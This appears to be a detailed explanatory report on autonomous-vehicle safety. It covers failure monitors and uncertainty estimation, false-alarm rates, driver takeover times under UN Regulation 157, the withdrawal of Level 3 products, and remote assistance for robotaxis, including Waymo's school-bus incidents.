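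The system also did not always recover after detecting an unfamiliar situation. Even the cautious ensemble failed in 58% of the roundabout runs, and the researchers acknowledge that measuring epistemic uncertainty and planning around it is not always enough. This is likely because the cautious rule can choose only among paths the networks can evaluate. If none of them has learned how a roundabout works, the path with the best worst-case rating may still be wrong. The researchers therefore added a version, AdaRIP, that requests an expert takeover when the variance is high and learns from the expert's response.

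### Tests on newer models

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues published an audit of failure monitors on VAD, an end-to-end planner, and LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images. They measured each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

For LaneSegNet, a failure meant that the lanes it drew were on average more than half a metre from their true positions. Novelty detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Monitors trained on past errors did better, reaching 0.78 when they used the network's internal activity. But a monitor that received only the finished map reached 0.83, and adding the internal activity brought no measurable gain.

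The pattern was the same for VAD, where a plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path. A monitor trained on the planner's internal activity scored 0.87, while one given only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path scored 0.92. The second result is partly circular because the planned path also determines whether a plan counts as a failure, so Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison for events such as contact with the road boundary. Internal activity again gave no measurable improvement.

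These monitors rank frames by risk fairly well but miss many failures. When LaneSegNet's output monitor rejected the riskiest 40% of frames, 23% of the remaining frames were failures, and a car that rejected 40% of its maps could hardly drive. The 23% is not a crash rate, because half a metre of map error is often harmless.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. It found that entropy can stay low for most of a failed attempt, with only a brief spike near the start of the failure. Averaging over the whole attempt hides the spike, so the method uses the highest value from a sliding window instead. This substantially improved failure prediction on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks.

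The warning can also come late. In seven real-world robot tasks, *LM-X* (2026) triggered an alarm when uncertainty rose sharply, using a threshold that caused false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. The alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure, up from 0.93 seconds without large-scale pretraining. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in 1.54 seconds.

Experiments with robot arms are weak evidence about traffic, but they do show that larger models don't automatically give early warnings. Some driving models write out their reasoning, which could include statements of uncertainty. Wagner and colleagues found that the paths of such models often contradict their text, so uncertainty expressed in the text may have little connection with the path the car is about to take.

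### Predicting disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves automated mode, either because its software cannot continue or because the driver takes over. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a predictor of these events trained on three months of BMW test drives. The predictor used up to ten seconds of data on the car's motion and the number of objects detected, with no access to the driving software's internal workings. It distinguished sequences that led to a disengagement from successful ones with more than 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead, two seconds earlier than comparable methods.

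Later versions added more information. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used the car's planned paths, with more than 2,600 disengagements as examples. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) combined motion data with camera images. The images revealed generally difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, several seconds before a failure, and the motion data showed sudden braking or swerving just before it.

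Kuhn's dissertation *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports the best results, from a system that combined all three kinds of input. Its overall accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 85.1% using images alone. When predicting seven seconds ahead, it caught over 86% of failures and raised false alarms in less than 15% of successful sequences.

Seven seconds is a long warning, in which a car travels about 97 metres at 50 km/h. But if the system judged every ten-second stretch of driving separately, a 15% false-alarm rate would mean 54 false alarms an hour. The researchers found that disengagements are predictable, but they did not test whether a passenger could tolerate the alarms.

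A disengagement doesn't always mean the car failed. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of company reports in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. A predictor trained on such events therefore learns to predict test drivers' unease as well as the car's failures.

### How rare dangers produce false alarms

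Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when dangers are rare. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, makes one judgement per mile, and meets 100 dangerous situations that are new to it. If the detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary miles, it gives 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The fleet then has an alarm roughly every 913 miles, and only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

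Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other, by amounts that depend on how the scores are spread. The table assumes that the scores for ordinary miles and for dangerous miles follow bell curves of the same width, with the distance between them chosen to match the example.

| False-alarm rate | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms justified | Miles per alarm |
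|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% | 913 |
| 0.01% | 85 | 15 | 100 | 46% | 5,400 |
| 0.001% | 68 | 32 | 10 | 87% | 12,800 |

Lowering the threshold from the 0.1% row to the 1% row detects four more dangers but adds 9,000 false alarms. Raising it until most alarms are justified makes the system miss about a third of the dangers.

The detector in this example is far better than the monitors in the audit. Under the same bell-curve assumption, its AUROC would be 0.9996. A monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 measured for VAD would catch about 14 of the 100 dangers at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. To catch 95, it would raise false alarms on about 35% of ordinary miles. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and large path errors are not the same as dangerous novelties, but these differences are too small to account for the gap.

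Assuming one judgement per mile also understates the number of false alarms. A car that judges its surroundings ten times a second makes 1,200 judgements per mile at 30 mph. A 0.1% false-alarm rate per judgement could mean about one false judgement every mile, though these would come in bursts because successive judgements resemble each other. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per mile or per hour, and require uncertainty to persist for a moment before the car reacts.

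Better training data lower the proportion of alarms that are justified. Suppose more coverage reduced the number of dangerous situations new to the system from 100 to 10. An unchanged detector would then give 9 or 10 correct alarms and still about 1,000 false ones. The road would be safer, but fewer than 1% of alarms would be justified. A developer that improves coverage therefore also has to reduce false alarms to keep alarms credible.

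### Silent failures

The table assumes that dangerous situations raise the uncertainty score, but in a silent failure they don't. Suppose 20 of the 100 dangerous novelties produce the same scores as ordinary driving. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 76 of the other 80 and almost certainly none of the 20. Allowing ten times as many false alarms raises the total only to about 80. To miss only 5 of the 100, the detector would have to catch at least 15 of the silent ones, which would mean a false alarm on about 75% of ordinary miles.

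Every estimator can fail silently. Networks trained on the same recordings may all have learned to follow the lane markings, so they would disagree little at the trench. A novelty detector may score a worker and a stop sign as familiar, and a failure predictor may never have been trained on a similar mistake. Conformal calibration can't help, because it only sets a threshold for the score it is given.

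It is hard to say how common silent failures are. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, in which the car detects a problem, from active ones, in which it detects none and the driver steps in. Silent failures in testing would be among the active ones. But the 80% of disengagements that test drivers started can't serve as an estimate, because many were precautions. In those cases, the car might have handled the situation or raised its own alarm a second later.

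One reply is that a separate monitor would catch what the driving system misses. In TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, Eckehard Steinbach, who worked on the BMW studies with Kuhn, says the main advantage of their predictor is that "we completely ignore what the car thinks." In the September 2026 audit, monitors without access to the networks' internal activity did at least as well as those with it, which supports part of this argument.

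The benefit of a second monitor depends on how often it misses the same dangers as the car. If the car misses 5 dangers in 100 and the monitor independently misses 5%, both will miss 0.25% of dangers. If both tend to fail in the same unfamiliar scenes, the monitor might miss three of the five dangers the car misses, and the combined miss rate would be 3%. Either way, a second monitor with its own 0.1% false-alarm rate would nearly double the number of false alarms.

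A learned monitor is likely to miss some of the same situations as the driving model. TUM says that its system can recognise a critical situation only if its training data included similar ones, and that data came from about 2,500 driver interventions. Such a monitor therefore also has trouble with rare situations, and it has far fewer examples to learn from than the driving model. It may well catch familiar failures that the car doesn't detect, but the evidence doesn't show that it would catch new ones.

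Monitors that don't rely on learned examples are more independent. Such a monitor could compare the planned path with raw laser returns and stop the car before it hits anything solid, whatever the object is. Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe planners that go further and avoid every position other road users could reach. These planners can guarantee safety even in unfamiliar cases, but they drive too cautiously in ordinary traffic. Both approaches also detect only physical conflicts. A closed lane contains nothing to hit until the car reaches the crew, and a stop sign gives the same laser return whether it is fixed in the ground or held by a worker.

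A monitor can also use information the car's sensors don't provide, such as road authorities' notices of planned closures. Checking these notices could have stopped Waymo's cars in April 2026 even if every onboard network had classified the road as ordinary, but it would not help at the utility crew's trench if the crew had not reported its work.

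## Handing control to a driver in the car

Suppose the uncertainty monitor works, and a Level 3 car on a motorway detects that it can't handle the road ahead. It alerts its driver, who is watching a film. The outcome now depends on how quickly she can start driving competently and how much time the car has left her.

### From the alert to the first action

The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, free her hands, reach the wheel and pedals, work out why the alert sounded, choose a response and carry it out. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed these steps in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, using 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator without a moving platform. The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h on a German motorway. One group drove manually, a second supervised the automation, and the other two read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet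 until the alert sounded. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the drivers to complete each step after a drive with heavy distraction.

| Step | Time after the alert |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 seconds |

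Many drivers therefore took control of the car several seconds before they knew what was beside or behind it. At 120 km/h, a car travels 133 metres in four seconds. A driver who swerves out of a closed lane within that distance may not know whether the next lane is free.

The distracted drivers made these checks up to five seconds later than people who had been driving manually. Drivers who had only supervised the automation also reacted later than manual drivers, so watching the road did not keep them fully ready.

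### Average takeover times

Most experiments report a single number, the takeover time. It usually runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, which many researchers define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

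The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study to isolate the effect of each factor. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. Alerts with sound or vibration shortened the takeover by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual ones, and closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though five or fewer studies tested each of these. Age had no consistent effect.

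The time available mattered as much as any of these. Drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer, and the slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to motivation, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. A slow takeover can therefore be a sign of care, while a driver who takes over very quickly can be swerving in panic.

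Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and lists a non-urgent experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, about one driver in 125 would take more than ten seconds, and one in 1,000 would take nearly 14 seconds or longer.

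Some of those drivers could have responded faster if they had needed to. But the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their figures can't establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### From the first action to steady control

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how much the car wandered within its lane, and how many small, quick steering corrections the driver made, in the minute after the automation switched off. They report results for 37 drivers on a simulated three-lane motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

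Both measures were low for the first ten seconds, then rose sharply and settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. This suggests that drivers only began to steer actively after the first ten seconds. Their gaze was steadier after the regular switch-offs, which they could anticipate, than after those that happened while they were looking away. Real takeover requests are usually closer to the second kind.

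This does not mean that a driver is unsafe for 40 seconds. Once drivers had settled, the variation in lane position was only 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and somewhat more variation on an open motorway may be harmless. The paper's statistics imply that the steering comparisons over time used only 20 to 24 of the 37 drivers.

The time a driver needs depends on what she has to do. If she only has to brake in her own lane, she may manage it within three seconds. If cones have closed her lane and she has to merge between two lorries, she first has to check her mirrors, which took the distracted drivers in Kuehn's study 12 to 15 seconds. She then has to steer precisely at the point when the drivers in Merat's study were steering worst.

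The driver also has to make a good decision. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people in a simulator respond to suggestions from an automated car that was sometimes wrong. When participants had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available. When they had less time, they tended to fall back on a simple cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. However, the study defined the best choice by participants' own ratings of what they stood to gain or lose, so the 3.5-second threshold reflects how consistently people decide, not how well they avoid crashes.

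A car cannot easily tell whether its driver is ready to take over. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that nears unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and replies that she is ready, but her reply doesn't show whether she has understood the scene or is simply doing as the car asked. A car that can hold a conversation could test her better by asking which lane is open, but answering takes up attention and time she needs for driving. Feng finds no evidence yet that such conversations improve takeovers.

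### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to react, but other features of the experiments probably make them faster. Most of the studies tested each participant in several conditions, and practised drivers who expect another takeover request respond sooner. Kuehn and colleagues also told their participants that the automation would recognise every situation it couldn't handle. These conditions differ from those of an owner whose car has driven her through 200 uneventful traffic jams before its first takeover request.

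Researchers can get closer to real conditions with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human drives the car while the participant believes it is driving itself. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used this method with 30 people on public roads. Each participant received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes of apparent automation. In 38% of cases, the participant was already looking at the road. In 72%, the participant looked at the instrument panel before putting their hands on the wheel, moving their foot to the pedal and switching off the automation. The details and order of these actions varied, but every participant had switched off the automation within ten seconds.

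That is encouraging, although 30 people are too few to rule out a slow minority. If 9% of all drivers needed more than ten seconds, a sample of 30 would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them. Five or six minutes is also too short for most people to fall asleep or become absorbed in a long film.

Liang and colleagues cite company reports on 1,143 takeovers, in which the average time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. The drivers were testers paid to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer using a tablet would take over. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) describes a study closer to ordinary use, in which 20 people rode through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area with a hidden driver at the controls and took over in situations that were not urgent.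 Carmakers designed the first Level 3 products for this kind of traffic jam, but the study does not test the urgent takeovers that worry engineers most.

### Choosing a time budget

Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time. If the car allows seven seconds and the driver takes three to make her first deliberate input, she has a four-second buffer to complete the manoeuvre. If she takes eight, the buffer is negative and the car reaches the hazard before she responds.

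Many experiments use a budget of seven seconds, following an influential 2013 study, even though that study reported that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after seven seconds. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. But in eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could not show whether more time would have been better.

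Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. In an experiment that tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, 10 seconds worked best, because longer budgets made takeovers less efficient without making them much safer. Drivers may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, since they can't yet see any reason for it. However, older people in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15, which suggests that the most comfortable time budget differs from the most efficient one.

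A fairly short time budget can be enough for a driver to avoid a physical obstacle. *Wizard-of-Oz studies on test track and public roads* (Pipkorn, 2021) describes tests in which the takeover request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have hit an object. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports that all the drivers avoided the object in both conditions and that the earlier request led to safer responses. The test track had no surrounding traffic to check for, which makes an evasive manoeuvre much simpler.

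### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records (2020), but the United States is not one of them. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h and add provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

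The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. When the car issues one, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in displays, but this doesn't stop the driver from using a phone. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, unless a severe fault forces it to act earlier. If the need to hand over is foreseeable, for example because the motorway ends, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't take over.

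The car must normally wait ten seconds for the driver, but the hazard may be much less than ten seconds away. The system therefore also has to deal with sudden dangers during the wait, including by emergency braking. The regulation makes the system responsible for every situation it meets while it is active, including its own failures.

The United Nations' newer global rules for fully automated driving cover a wider range of systems and rely more on the manufacturer's documented case that its system is safe than on fixed values like the ten seconds.

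At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. If nobody has responded by then, it needs more road to stop. The table assumes the car holds its speed while it waits and then brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | about 200 metres |
| 95 km/h | 264 metres | 87 metres | about 350 metres |
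| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | about 525 metres |

Manufacturers typically quote a range of 200 to 300 metres for long-range radar and laser sensors, which applies to large objects in clear conditions. At 60 km/h, a car can detect a stopped vehicle, wait ten seconds for its driver and still stop in time if she does not respond. At 130 km/h, a car that detects the same vehicle at 250 metres would reach it in less than seven seconds. If the car slows gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, as soon as it issues the takeover demand, the distance it needs to wait ten seconds and then stop falls from 525 to about 340 metres, which is still beyond the range of most sensors.

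### Which situations leave time for a handover

On a fast road, a car can give its driver enough time to take over only if it receives information about the problem from a source other than its own sensors. The clearest case is a planned closure, where a car that has received the road authority's notice can request a takeover two kilometres ahead. At 130 km/h, that gives the driver 55 seconds, longer than the drivers in Merat's study needed to settle. With the right data, a car could have given its driver as much warning of the Phoenix closures that Waymo's robotaxis entered. A car can give similar warning of forecast snow, a motorway exit or the end of the mapped road.

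Debris behind a lorry leaves a driver almost no time to take over. The original text of Regulation 157, available on the legal research site Lexploria, sets the minimum following distance as the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. Suppose a car follows a lorry at 80 km/h with a gap of two seconds, or 44 metres. The lorry passes over a ladder lying in the lane, and the car can see the ladder only when it emerges from under the trailer. The car would hit the ladder two seconds later, before an average driver, who needs 2.72 seconds, had made her first input. The car could stop in about 42 metres if it recognised the danger within half a second and braked hard on a dry road.

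The software therefore has to handle the ladder alone. If it hasn't learned from its training data to tell a ladder from a shadow, even an alert driver can't make up for that. Level 3 automation reduces the need for training data covering situations the car can foresee, but barely reduces it for sudden ones.

Situations such as an unreported closure fall in between, and the outcome depends on speed. If the car recognises the first cones at 200 metres, the driver has 12 seconds at 60 km/h but only 5.5 at 130. Slowing down at the first sign of something unfamiliar can give the driver several more seconds. On a fast road it also increases the risk of a rear-end collision, so developers can't have the car brake for every unclear shape.

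### Constant supervision as an alternative

At Level 2, the driver supervises constantly, which avoids the delay of a takeover. The UN rules for such systems, published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver. In principle, the driver can react even to a hazard that the software has missed and therefore cannot request a takeover for.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers take control when they need to. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

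These drivers saw what was ahead but apparently expected the car to deal with it. They had learned to trust the automation during half an hour of faultless driving, and the instructions did not change that. Some may also have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt on a test track, so the crash rate on a public road could be lower. With only 76 drivers in the sample, the true rate under these test conditions could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19% to 39%. But the result shows that checking a driver's gaze with a camera can't establish that she is ready to act.

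In the related test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues, the automation issued a request to take over before drivers reached the object, and none crashed. This favours a clear request over silent supervision, since drivers then know that the car will not handle the problem. However, the researchers made sure the request came in time. In a silent failure there would be no request, and a driver watching a film would be less able to notice the object than any of the drivers who crashed.

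### Level 3 cars on the market

Honda offered the first Level 3 car in 2021, leasing 100 of them in Japan. The car could drive itself in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, an option on its S-Class and EQS saloons that worked in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In 2025 Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h, provided the car stayed in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The company also offered Drive Pilot in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, available in Germany on the 7 Series from 2024, was also limited to 60 km/h, but it could drive in the dark as well.

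Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026, when they updated the cars that carried them, and blamed weak demand and the high cost of the technology. The systems' limits help explain the weak demand. A car that takes over only in motorway traffic jams gives its owner a few minutes of free time on some journeys, and the option is expensive. A Level 2 system costs less and works at full motorway speed, and newer ones also work on city streets, although the driver has to keep watching. Mercedes has turned to a system of that kind for now. It still plans a successor to Drive Pilot and had earlier set a goal of 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

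Other manufacturers are continuing. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for limited use, a Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. General Motors and Ford have each announced systems for 2028 that will let American drivers take their eyes off the road.

The withdrawals are evidence about what customers will pay for, not evidence that drivers responded too late or that the cars crashed. Neither Mercedes nor BMW appears to have published how far customers drove with the systems active, how often the cars requested a takeover, how quickly people responded or how many failed to. The data probably exist, because Regulation 157 requires each car to record its transition demands, emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres. These records would be more useful than another simulator study because they come from owners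 who were used to the automation and did not know a request was coming.

A crash-free record would prove little by itself. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers on Waymo's city streets. It would need more in slow motorway traffic, where serious injuries are probably rarer. Takeovers are far more frequent than serious crashes, so data from even a few thousand cars could have shown how many owners fail to respond within ten seconds.

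Those figures would still apply mainly to low speeds. At 60 km/h, the car can usually stop within its sensor range whether or not the driver responds, so a slow takeover does little more than block a lane. The planned increase to 130 km/h removes most of that safety margin.

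## Asking a remote human for help

Unlike a Level 3 car on a motorway, a robotaxi that has stopped at a lane closure can wait while a remote assistant studies the scene. But the assistant may be too busy to answer, or may give the wrong answer. Waymo's cars ran into both problems within four weeks, the first during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 and the second at a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

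### From the request to the answer

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff, and their replies describe broadly similar procedures. The driving software sends a request when it meets a situation where human judgement might help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example for the company's driverless lorries. When one of Motional's cars meets unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops and sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check in some situations where the software could confidently proceed.

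The company's system then passes the request to an available assistant. Waymo's system sends it only to people certified for that type of request. At Zoox, the assistant's screen shows what the car's sensors detect and the car's planned next action.

The assistant can usually answer a question of fact, approve the car's plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Some of Waymo's requests are simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean. Others come after something has gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo assistant in Michigan called 911 after a robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the kerb.

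Waymo says in its letter that the average request gets an answer in "a matter of seconds". The driving software stays in control in the meantime, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before anyone answers. If an Aurora lorry gets no answer, it pulls off the freeway. If nobody can help a Motional car remotely, the car stays where it is, and the company may send staff to it.

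### When the car can reject an answer

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. In its letter, Waymo cites a video in which an assistant suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. The software could make the car wait because it was tracking the cyclist with the car's own sensors.

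That protection is much weaker when the car requests help with what something means. If its software couldn't determine whether a worker's STOP sign applies to it, the car has little basis for rejecting the human's answer. Its sensors may confirm that the road beyond the worker is empty, but they can't confirm that the car is allowed to go.

### Advice and remote driving

Tesla's remote operators can drive the car as well as advise it. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort. An operator can take over only if the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

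Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

Remote driving could help at the lane closure if a car rejected every path an assistant suggested. But the operator has to react to live video, so any delay in the connection adds to the stopping distance. If the video and the operator's command take a total of 0.3 seconds to travel, and the operator needs one second to react, the car covers almost 6 metres at 10 mph before it starts to brake, and over 17 metres at 30 mph. Tesla's limit removes much of the danger, but 6 metres is still a long way beside a road crew.

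Markey's office cites a 2019 study suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

### Delay, location and licences

The table draws on the companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's staff. Delay is the time information takes to travel one way between car and assistant, excluding the time the assistant needs to look and respond.

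| Company | One-way delay | Where remote staff work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | Michigan | US |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with physical disabilities |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | United States | US |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years |
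| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States | US |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk and objects in particular to Waymo's overseas centres, but the objection is weak for remote assistance. Answering from the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that takes several seconds anyway, and the car doesn't rely on the assistant to avoid a collision. A long loss of connection would matter more, but Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if that happens.

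The objection about licences is stronger, because many of the questions a remote assistant might get depend on local traffic law. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve, and a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Only error rates could show whether that training is as good as experience of American roads.

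None of the letters gives an error rate. Waymo says it measures whether its assistants answer correctly and how long they take per request, and immediately decertifies anyone who makes a mistake until they have retrained. Judging people on speed as well as accuracy could encourage hasty answers, especially if, as Koopman estimates, a complicated scene takes tens of seconds or more to understand. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline, but the letter includes no audit findings on how often assistants were right.

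Working hours vary widely too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours, excluding breaks, and rest for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work.

### How often humans step in

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive human help. May Mobility argued that the figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests is not very informative because the software resolves most requests on its own. It also said requests per mile have fallen.

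Waymo has a point about the raw count, since a check for litter and a path around a trench would each count once. But Markey also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would address much of Waymo's objection, but the companies withheld it too.

The number of remote assistants sets only a loose limit on how often cars can get help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars driving more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one every three miles. The actual rate could be anywhere below that, or higher if answers take less time.

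Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at steering around obstacles, but the percentages don't show how many remote interactions there were.

### The wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it.

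The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

At the bus, the car correctly detected a problem and stopped, but the human who was available to help decided wrongly. The car would have been safer without human help, provided it had waited for the bus to leave.

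The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office wonders whether the assistant lacked an American licence or received outdated images. The assistant's location makes a missing licence less likely, because Waymo's assistants without US licences are in the Philippines. An ordinary delay in the images doesn't explain the error. The stop arms were out before the request and still out when the car moved off, so images a fraction of a second old would have shown them.

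The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles passing the bus prompted the robotaxi's question, although the NTSB's page gives only the order of events. If The Star is right, human drivers breaking the law made the robotaxi uncertain, and seeing them may also have misled the remote assistant.

The NTSB's page still described its findings as preliminary in September 2026, and no later finding has appeared. Koopman predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, putting it in early 2027 at the soonest.

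### The other school-bus incidents

Most of the evidence on Waymo's earlier school-bus violations points to the driving software rather than remote staff. NHTSA opened a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September, a robotaxi there had come out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, near pupils getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

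By December the Austin school district had reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Atlanta's schools knew of six.

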